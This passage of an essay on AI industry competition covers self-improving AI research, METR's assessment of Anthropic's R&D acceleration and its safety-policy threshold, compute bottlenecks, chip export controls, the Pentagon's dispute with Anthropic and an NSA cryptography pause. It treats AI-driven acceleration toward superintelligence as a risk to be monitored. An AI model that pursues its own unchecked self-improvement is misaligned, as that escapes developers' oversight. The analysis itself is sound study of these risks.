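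A bust would probably favour developers that had already raised their money. The $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in its listing could do for it what the 1980 share sale did for Apple. Google could keep paying for research with money from its other businesses. A developer that needed new investors every few months would have to merge, cut its research or stop training frontier models.

The leftover equipment would be less useful than fibre or railway track. Track can carry trains for decades, and engineers raised the capacity of old fibre by improving the equipment at each end. RealClearMarkets' *The AI Investment Boom Is Quietly Entering Mania Territory* (2025) points out that AI chips go out of date faster than the buildings that house them. If $100 billion of track lasts 40 years and $100 billion of chips lasts five, the track loses an average of $2.5 billion in value a year and the chips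 lose $20 billion, so the chips have to earn back their cost eight times as fast.

Even free chips may not be worth running. If an old chip uses 50 cents of electricity on a job that a new chip can do for 40 cents, including its purchase price, the old chip has no value for that job. A bust would ease this problem somewhat, because chip makers with fewer customers would probably release new designs more slowly. Start-ups might then have a few years of cheap computing, rather than the decades of use that railway track offered.

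The buildings and their power connections should last much longer, and Duke University expects infrastructure like this to support later innovation. Open-weight models that people had already downloaded would survive too.

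## What changes when the product helps to build its successor?

Engineers have used computers to design better computers since the 1960s. A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many for people to arrange by hand, so engineers use software to place them, connect them and check the design for errors. A faster processor runs that software faster, which helps engineers design the next one. AI now has a similar loop, called self-improvement feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

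Using computers to design better computers sped up the whole industry rather than giving one company an ever-growing lead, mainly because rivals could buy the same tools. IBM wrote its own design software in the 1960s, but since the 1980s specialist firms such as Cadence and Synopsys have sold design software to chip makers. Intel and AMD could both buy it, and AMD's engineers could run it on computers with Intel chips.

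### When a developer keeps its best model for itself

An AI developer can use a new model for its own research before anyone else has it. Anthropic's researchers had Claude Mythos Preview before outsiders did, and in March 2026 the company was already asking them how much the model helped, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Until a developer releases a model, competitors can't use it or learn from its answers.

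Suppose a developer uses each new model for two months before releasing it. A competitor that pays for access gets the same help two months later. If the developer never released the model, the competitor would get no help from it.

Keeping a model private is expensive, though. If a model would earn $2 billion over six months before a better one replaced it, holding it back for the first two months would cost about $670 million in lost sales, and the extra research would have to be worth more than that. A developer that needs revenue to pay for its next model can't hold models back for long, while one with plenty of money from investors or another business has more choice.

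### How a time lead can become a capability lead

A leader's time lead is the number of months since it was at the follower's present level. Its capability lead is how much better its product is than the follower's at a given moment. Even if the time lead stays fixed, the capability lead may grow, depending on how AI improves.

Let A be the amount of research a model can do with a given amount of computing power, and let t be time in years. In the simplest case of steady growth,

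dA/dt = kA

where k is a constant. The model improves by the same percentage every year, so A = e^(kt) if it starts at 1. A follower on the same path but τ years behind has e^(k(t − τ)). Dividing one by the other gives e^(kτ), which doesn't depend on t. The leader's model is always better by the same ratio.

Now suppose that AI does the research, so a model that is twice as able does twice as much of it, and that each unit of research brings the same percentage improvement. The percentage growth rate then rises along with A, and the equation becomes

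dA/dt = kA²

With k = 0.5 and a starting level of 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.5t). If the follower is three months behind, the leader's ability divided by the follower's is

1 + 0.125/(1 − 0.5t)

The ratio of the leader's level to the follower's is 1.125 at the start, 1.25 after one year and 2.25 after 1.8 years. By then the leader has reached 10 and the follower 4.4, although the follower is still three months behind.

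The table compares this with slower kinds of growth. In every row, the leader starts at the same level and speed, and the follower stays three months behind.

| Growth equation | Leader ÷ follower at t = 0 | At t = 1 | At t = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = 0.5 | 1.143 | 1.091 | 1.070 |
| dA/dt = 0.5A | 1.133 | 1.133 | 1.133 |
| dA/dt = 0.5A^1.5 | 1.129 | 1.174 | 1.240 |
| dA/dt = 0.5A² | 1.125 | 1.250 | 2.250 |

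The squared equation is an assumption about growth, and nobody has found that AI follows it. It can't hold for long, because it implies infinite ability at t = 2. The four rows also look almost the same at the start, so a small gap between developers today is weak evidence about which row is right.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most detailed evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

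METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the combined score that Epoch AI publishes. On that scale, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

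When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This could mean Anthropic was pulling away from its competitors, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results for public models alone could reflect a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the underlying pace. Including recent unreleased models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so they were probably not just finding what they were looking for.

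Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) did not explain the change.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it described what kinds of evidence were missing. Even the people who saw everything were unsure how to interpret much of it.

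Lorica notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear right answers, so it may not show how quickly AI is improving at work that is harder to grade.

Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is helping to improve itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, when AI was contributing far less to research. That acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists other possible causes of a sudden jump in scores, including chance and an unusually large training run. The case that AI was helping to improve itself in 2026 therefore depends heavily on METR's judgement of the cause.

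### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the automation of research must be a plausible cause of the acceleration, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other resources.

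In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic allowed in a private version, which METR read, that it might already have passed a factor of 2, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

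Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast. It carries some weight because Anthropic has more data than anyone outside the company, but it isn't a second measurement that confirms METR's.

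Anthropic also reports that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and that in the second quarter the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't necessarily more useful code. In the March poll, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could with no AI.

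Such polls are weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and METR's own research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic accepted that the true gain in March was probably somewhat less than fourfold.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed that AI developers publish measurements of how much research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents and how developers divide their computing power (*Anthropic's Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). It reported that Claude led 26% of its own AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure measures who does the work, so it could rise a lot without research speeding up much.

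### How much faster do the researchers have to be?

As Cotra explains, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

Models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find more efficient methods. If each accounted for half of past progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress.

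Second, researchers need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, methods improve at a pace that rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that it takes about four to nine times as much. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

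Other estimates differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had said that doubling it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was observing, which implies a gain of about 40 times. Because the experts disagree this much, we can learn little about the pace of progress from a staff survey that reports a fourfold or 12-fold gain.

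Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. He uses an equation in which

progress in methods ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

When AI makes researchers more productive, a developer has good reason to buy them more computers. Doubling both labour and computing power doubles progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Tadepalli concludes that once we count the extra computing power, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

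Tadepalli is writing about the computers used for experiments, so his claim is compatible with METR's finding about training compute. His disagreement with METR is also partly about what to count. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made them more useful, AI was an indirect cause of the gain. But the difference matters for competition, because a rival can buy computers but not Anthropic's internal models.

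### Can AI choose the right experiments?

A model that writes code quickly might still waste computing power on uninformative experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can avoid this. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model's own programming skill did not affect the result. A run ended after 40 hours of use of an H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

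The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, so it would need about 10 hours on the chip to reach a score that took the expert 23. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio is wide (1.15 to 4.37) because there were only eight problems, but all of it is above 1, the expert level.

Since December 2025 this efficiency had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Models were apparently getting much quicker at reaching a given result, but their final scores kept doubling about every 14.6 months, no faster than before. If final results matter most to AI progress, the study is much weaker evidence of a sudden acceleration.

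*TasteVal* also supplied the problems, and choosing a good problem may be harder. In a separate test called TASTE, Anthropic collected experienced researchers' preferences between the proposals in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Models agreed with those preferences about 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and Anthropic estimated that another human researcher would reach 77%.

Anthropic's data on everyday research are similarly mixed. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models to suggest the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

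AI can already do a whole research project when people define the goal. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents the problem of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

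### What could stop a lead from growing?

Experiments need computing power and time, so faster thinking and programming can speed up research only so much. Suppose a project takes ten days of thinking and programming and ten days of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 11 days instead of 20, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the project would go only twice as fast.

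Once Claude was producing much more code at Anthropic, the people who had to review it couldn't keep up. Anthropic has since added an automatic reviewer. A company can sometimes remove a bottleneck by automating that step too, but it can't remove a shortage of chips that way.

Economists disagree about how far extra research labour can make up for scarce computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Its basic model suggested that labour could largely replace computing power. A second model assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models, and it found that research needs both, so extra labour would soon achieve little without more computing power. The same data therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on whether researchers can learn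 what they need from small experiments.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. A bottleneck could also appear later.

Researchers tend to make the easier discoveries first, so later ones take more work. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked whether AI could keep accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed number of chips. They argued that this depends on how much more efficient software becomes each time the total research ever done doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, AI that does its own research will improve faster and faster. If efficiency less than doubles, growth will slow down. Based on past efficiency gains, they concluded that acceleration was plausible.

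The earlier table shows how much this matters to a follower. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. If each doubling of total research brings half a doubling in ability, growth follows the first row and the leader's advantage shrinks. If it brings one full doubling, growth follows the second row, and if it brings two, the third. The fourth row requires that ideas never get harder to find. Even in the third row, which is already optimistic about research, the leader is only 24% ahead after 1.8 years.

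Cotra argues that faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI has to keep increasing researchers' productivity just to maintain the new pace. A company could therefore double its pace once without accelerating any further. She still thinks continued acceleration is reasonable to expect, and that simply extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. One year of data from one company is very little evidence for that extrapolation.

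Followers can still hire the leader's researchers and copy its methods. Anthropic redacted details of its progress, which suggests it thinks they would be useful to competitors.

Copying could become harder when a company's models help to build their successors. A researcher who leaves can take ideas to a new employer but not the model that did much of the research. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so outsiders can't distil a model that the company keeps internal. A follower can still distil the leader's released models, which would limit how far behind it falls if the leader kept releasing them. In early 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, so copying was still quick.

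In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the effects of AI will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate mostly covers tasks that a computer can check.

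If they are right, a developer could have a much better model but gain little from it commercially. A hospital that needs two years to approve and adopt an AI system won't switch suppliers every time a new model comes out. But this argument is stronger for hospitals than for AI developers, which already use new models within weeks of training them. Slow customers would limit what a leading developer earned from its advantage, but the advantage could still grow inside the laboratory.

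### A new kind of race, or a stronger form of an old one?

Earlier industries also had increasing returns. In Klepper's account, a firm with more sales could afford more research, which brought it more sales. Todd describes the same loop in AI, where better models earn more money, which pays for the computing power to train better ones. By his figures, the combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracked grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026.

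A large television maker's advantage came from its sales, so an equally large rival could match its research. With self-improvement feedback, an AI developer's advantage would also come from its previous model. Two developers with the same revenue, staff and computers could then progress at different rates because one had a better model helping its researchers.

The gap between developers could show which process is stronger. Epoch AI's top score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a follower that is six months behind is about seven points behind. If the leader's pace then doubles to 28 points a year, the gap a year later will depend on when, or whether, the follower speeds up too.

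| What the follower does | Gap after one year | Time behind after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its pace at the same time | 7 points | 3 months |
| Doubles its pace six months later | 14 points | 6 months |
| Keeps its old pace | 21 points | 9 months |

We would expect the first row if AI tools spread to everyone, as chip-design software did. In the second row, the follower repeats the leader's path, so the time lead stays the same while the capability lead doubles. The time lead grows only in the third row, as we would expect if the leader had a private advantage that competitors couldn't copy.

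A growing time lead wouldn't be enough to identify the cause, because the leader might have bought more computers. A better test would compare developers with similar computing power and staff. If the gaps between developers mainly matched differences in their spending, AI would look like a more intense version of the industries that Klepper studied. If one developer kept extending its lead over equally well-funded rivals, especially after its researchers began using a new internal model, that would be good evidence of a new kind of race.

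The available figures don't yet show a growing lead. Chinese models' lag behind American ones has no clear trend. Meta fell further behind Anthropic between July and November 2026, but a change in Artificial Analysis's tests or problems at Meta could explain that. Most comparisons cover only released models. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a much better unreleased model, public scores might not show that a lead had grown or that a follower had caught up.

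For now, the older kind of increasing returns explains the standings reasonably well, because the loop from revenue to computing power is large and visible. METR's findings make an additional private advantage plausible. Anthropic's proposed measurements of computing power would help to distinguish the two effects if its competitors also published them and outsiders could compare the companies' internal models. If a follower then matched the leader's computing power but went from six months behind to nine within a year, the wider gap would be hard to explain by money alone.

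## What changes when governments treat the product as a weapon?

A Chinese developer can't match an American rival's computing power just by spending more, because the US government restricts sales of the best AI chips to Chinese companies. The government does this because frontier AI is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Radios, televisions, computers and email software also had military uses, and the US government restricted all of them at some point.

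### Controls on earlier products

On March 7, 1942, the War Production Board, which directed American industry during the war, ordered the country's 55 radio manufacturers to stop making civilian sets by April 22. Television production stopped too. Companies already had about $1 billion of war orders, half of them with makers of home radios, according to a newspaper clipping in *End of Wartime Civilian Radio Production*. The board expected some workers to lose their jobs during the changeover. The Office of Government Reports' *A Week of the War* told the public that 95% of the industry would convert to war work.

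The halt lasted until the war ended in 1945. It suspended competition for customers without giving any manufacturer a lead, since all of them had to stop and military orders replaced the lost sales. But it may have widened the gap between radio firms and outsiders, because firms with military contracts gained experience in electronics.

A later halt hurt one company much more than the others. In 1951, during the Korean War, the head of industrial mobilisation asked CBS to suspend mass production of colour televisions, and the National Production Authority then banned all commercial colour sets. According to Time, the television industry was more relieved than not. Most manufacturers were selling black-and-white sets, which the order didn't affect, while CBS's colour system depended on early sales. The government lifted the ban in 1953.

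Export limits on computers lasted much longer, but the government had to keep raising them. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of fast computers to communist countries. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised the general limit from 12.5 to 194 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and redefined a supercomputer as any machine rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more, according to HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993).

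By 1999 ordinary computers were reaching the supercomputer level. A fast Intel chip in a $2,000 PC was rated at about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel planned to pass 2,000 that year. At a July briefing published by BXA, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, the president's chief of staff said that a laptop costing a few thousand dollars would exceed the limit by autumn. A White House fact sheet predicted that tens of thousands of such machines would soon be available. In *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors*, Clinton (1999) added that European, Japanese and Asian companies could make them too, so keeping the limit would hurt American exports without improving security.

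The administration raised the limit for the riskier countries to 6,500 MTOPS, but part of the change could take effect only about 180 days after a report to Congress, according to the Federal Register (1999). Apple launched its Power Mac G4 during the wait. TechJunkie puts the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS, above the old limit and well below the new one. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes how Apple used the restriction to promote the computer. Its chief executive, Steve Jobs, boasted that the company could not export the G4 to over 50 countries, and a television advertisement surrounded it with tanks. In fact, Apple could export to those countries with a license, and it needed one for only a few months. It could export the G4 freely from January 2000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*.

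Early in 2000 the government announced that it would raise the limit again, to 12,300 MTOPS. The computer industry's trade association, CCIA (2000), welcomed the change as a "temporary reprieve", because it expected computers to reach the new limit too.

### Email encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software was harder to control because people could copy it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that encrypted email so that only the intended recipient could read it. The program soon spread abroad over the internet. At the time, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, and prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996.

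Companies could get permission to export encryption if they made it weak enough, which usually meant a 40-bit key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer testing a million a second would try them all in about 13 days. The 128-bit keys that Americans could use would take about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

Lotus, which sold the office email system Notes, tried a compromise. It gave foreign customers 64-bit keys, but included 24 of the bits in a form that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking agency, could read. The NSA had to guess only the other 40 bits, while everyone else had to guess all 64. This made Notes safer against criminals, but gave foreign governments an obvious reason to buy a different product.

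American companies therefore had to maintain two versions of their products and sell the weaker one abroad, where foreign competitors could offer strong encryption. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of most consumer encryption software after a review. The limits had lasted for most of the 1990s and had not stopped people abroad from getting strong encryption.

The government could stop radio production because it controlled the factories' materials and bought their output. It had much less control over computers that other countries could make, and even less over software that anyone could copy.

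### What a government does to a market contest

An ordinary customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. A government can also stop others from buying, and its intelligence agencies may be doing the same research as the supplier. A company negotiating with a government may therefore be dealing with a customer, a regulator and a rival at once.

Governments also have reason to care about relative gains. Suppose a chip sale would be worth $10 billion to American companies and $15 billion to Chinese ones. A chip maker would want the sale, and it would make both countries richer. But an American government that worried about China's military power might block it, because China would gain more.

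When a government treats a product as a weapon, a foreign company's commercial success can look like a security problem. In July 2026, about a week after Moonshot's Kimi K3 impressed American developers, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training. Officials had already spent months examining how Chinese companies got such chips, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), so the model's success can't have been the only reason for the accusation, though it probably made the matter more urgent.

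A government may also refuse to let a strategically important firm fail. In August 2025 the United States converted grants it had promised Intel, which had fallen behind in chip manufacturing, into a stake of about 10% in the company. If an AI developer ran out of money, a government could buy shares, guarantee its loans or push it to merge with a stronger firm. Such intervention would make a shakeout harder to predict from costs and sales. In Klepper's model a firm leaves the market when it can't cover its costs, but a developer with government support could keep training models at a loss.

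Secrecy also changes how firms compete. Klepper assumed that every firm could copy last year's improvements. If a government keeps an important result secret, domestic competitors can't learn from it, and the company that found it can't sell it. Foreign competitors may find the same result and face no such restriction.

### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule meant to close that route took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it (BIS, 2026).

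According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about 0.2% of the number Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule just by spreading the chips across several buildings.

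Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore face more paperwork than an American-owned competitor in the same country.

The early evidence of the rule's effect comes from reporters' unnamed sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, Moonshot would fall about 14 points behind between releases instead of seven.

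Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November, but one of those people said the new rule could delay it until 2027. The model was already late before the rule, which the same person blamed partly on better defences against distillation that American developers had built themselves. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, with a quarter as many parameters, and said a new design let it match much larger models. Chip controls may thus slow Chinese developers while giving them more reason to use each chip efficiently.

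A fixed limit will also cover more customers over time, as it did in 1999. If new chips are ten times as fast as an H100, 76 of them will reach the limit. But the government has more control over AI chips than it had over desktop computers, because Nvidia designs most of the best ones and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes them. So the chip controls could last longer than the computer limits did.

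### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government has also clashed with a leading American AI developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that limits the use of a company's products in defence work.

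Two courts reached different results in 2026. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

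The government's argument could apply to almost any developer, since they all update their models and decide what the models will refuse to do. A company that wants military customers may therefore have to give up some of that control.

Anthropic has kept growing despite the dispute. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 85 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. It could still lose more than that contract, because the designation may lead defence contractors to avoid Claude too. A smaller developer that relied on government work might not survive the same treatment.

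### Code-breaking research

Late in 2026 the government also became involved in what AI developers could research. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and are withholding their methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that American security agencies had said three days earlier that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat", and that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive networks to switch to newer encryption faster.

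The joint statement didn't announce a pause in research. But two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused such work at the NSA's request, according to *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). One of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA has since disputed the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

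Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering stricter rules, under which people in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the NSA might see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. The NSA breaks codes itself, so it would be regulating research that could help its own work.

Clearances would be a particular problem for companies that employ foreign researchers. One of the sources said some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

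One source in the same story said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. That comparison exaggerates the danger of losing the American lead, because the reported pause covered only cryptography, not AI development as a whole.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide how companies handle such work. Both views can be right if the restrictions are meant only to gain time. Export controls in the 1990s had to keep strong encryption from foreigners indefinitely, whereas a delay in 2026 would help if it lasted until banks, companies and governments had replaced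 the weaker systems. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish replacing their own weaker systems in the first half of 2027.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If so, a model's release date may be a weaker sign of its developer's technical progress than outsiders assume, and public rankings may leave out some competing models.

### Does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

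Nuclear technology is the usual example of a dual-use technology that governments brought under control. Frontier AI differs from it in ways that make the same kind of control harder.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Can others copy it? | Only with scarce materials and large plants | They can easily copy a trained model, but training a new one takes many chips |
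| Can outsiders inspect it? | Partly, by tracking materials and detecting tests | They can count chips, but it is hard to know what the chips are doing |
| Does it have a mass market? | No | Yes |

In 1946 Congress gave the US government ownership of the country's nuclear bomb materials and the plants that produced them. Officials could set research priorities and keep results secret without negotiating with shareholders. Today the government has to persuade, pay or compel AI companies such as Anthropic, which have their own shareholders.

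Makrehchi notes that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread easily once their developers release them. That is true of finished models, but a country that wants to train its own frontier model needs thousands of advanced chips. Chips therefore resemble bomb materials more than models do, so it makes sense that the United States has concentrated on them. The November rule also removed the previous administration's export classification for trained models.

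The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so its inspectors can check whether that much is missing. Nobody knows of an equivalent quantity for AI. Inspectors could count a data centre's chips and measure its electricity use, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and a stolen copy of a model fits on a few disks.

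Governments could keep bomb designs secret without any company losing customers. Anthropic and OpenAI sell products that anyone can use, so treating AI models like bombs would destroy most of their commercial value. Nuclear power has millions of customers, but they buy electricity and don't need access to a reactor.

Encryption software is a better precedent for AI models. Private companies and individuals wrote it, anyone could copy it, and ordinary people used it. That history suggests a government can delay a model's release but will struggle to control the model afterwards, especially if anyone can download it.

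### Is it better to be first or to spread the technology?

A government that treats AI as a weapon will want its own country to have the best model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained more from spreading a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, than from leading its invention. He thinks the spread depends mainly on training enough people to apply the technology.

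Suppose AI raises output by 10% at the firms that use it in one country, and by 8% in a second country, where the models are worse. If those firms produce 20% of the first country's output and 50% of the second's, total output rises by 2% in the first country and 4% in the second, so the country with worse models gains more.

Ding examines three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread new machine tools through many more industries and became the larger power. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and much of the chip industry. Government policy had helped its manufacturers take over the television industry, but the United States spread computers more widely and kept its economic lead.

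Three cases can't settle the question, and the United States had many other advantages, including its size. But the cases are evidence against assuming that a country wins by having the best firms in a new industry. Judging by the light use that Carollo and colleagues found, American companies are still far from using AI as fully as Ding's argument implies they should.

The main reply is that AI might give its leader a military advantage before the technology has time to spread. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligent AI could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. None of the industrial revolutions Ding studied involved a technology that could do its own research, so his cases can't rule out such an advantage.

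Being the only country with a powerful weapon may not be enough to control a rival. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still took control of Eastern Europe. The Americans had few bombs at first, and using them would have been catastrophic, so a more flexible technology might have given them more influence.

The military value of a lead in AI depends largely on whether a country can use it before others catch up. Chinese models trail American ones by months, while armed forces usually take years to buy and deploy new weapons. Unless the lead grows, it may be too short to matter for tanks or aircraft. It could matter more for code-breaking, where a government could use a new method almost immediately. But two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, so even there a lead may not last long.

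## Does racing make the product less safe?

A developer with a lead of only a few months has a reason to release its next model before it finishes testing, because every extra month means lost sales and gives rivals time to catch up. Companies that made televisions, PCs and email software also competed hard, and all of them sold products with serious faults.

### X-rays from colour televisions

In 1967 General Electric recalled about 90,000 large colour televisions because they could give off X-rays. Colour sets ran at a high voltage, which could cause some of their tubes to produce X-rays. *What You Should Know About X-Ray Radiation in TV Sets* (Lachenbruch, 1967) blamed a design error and reported that the sets were modified in the field.

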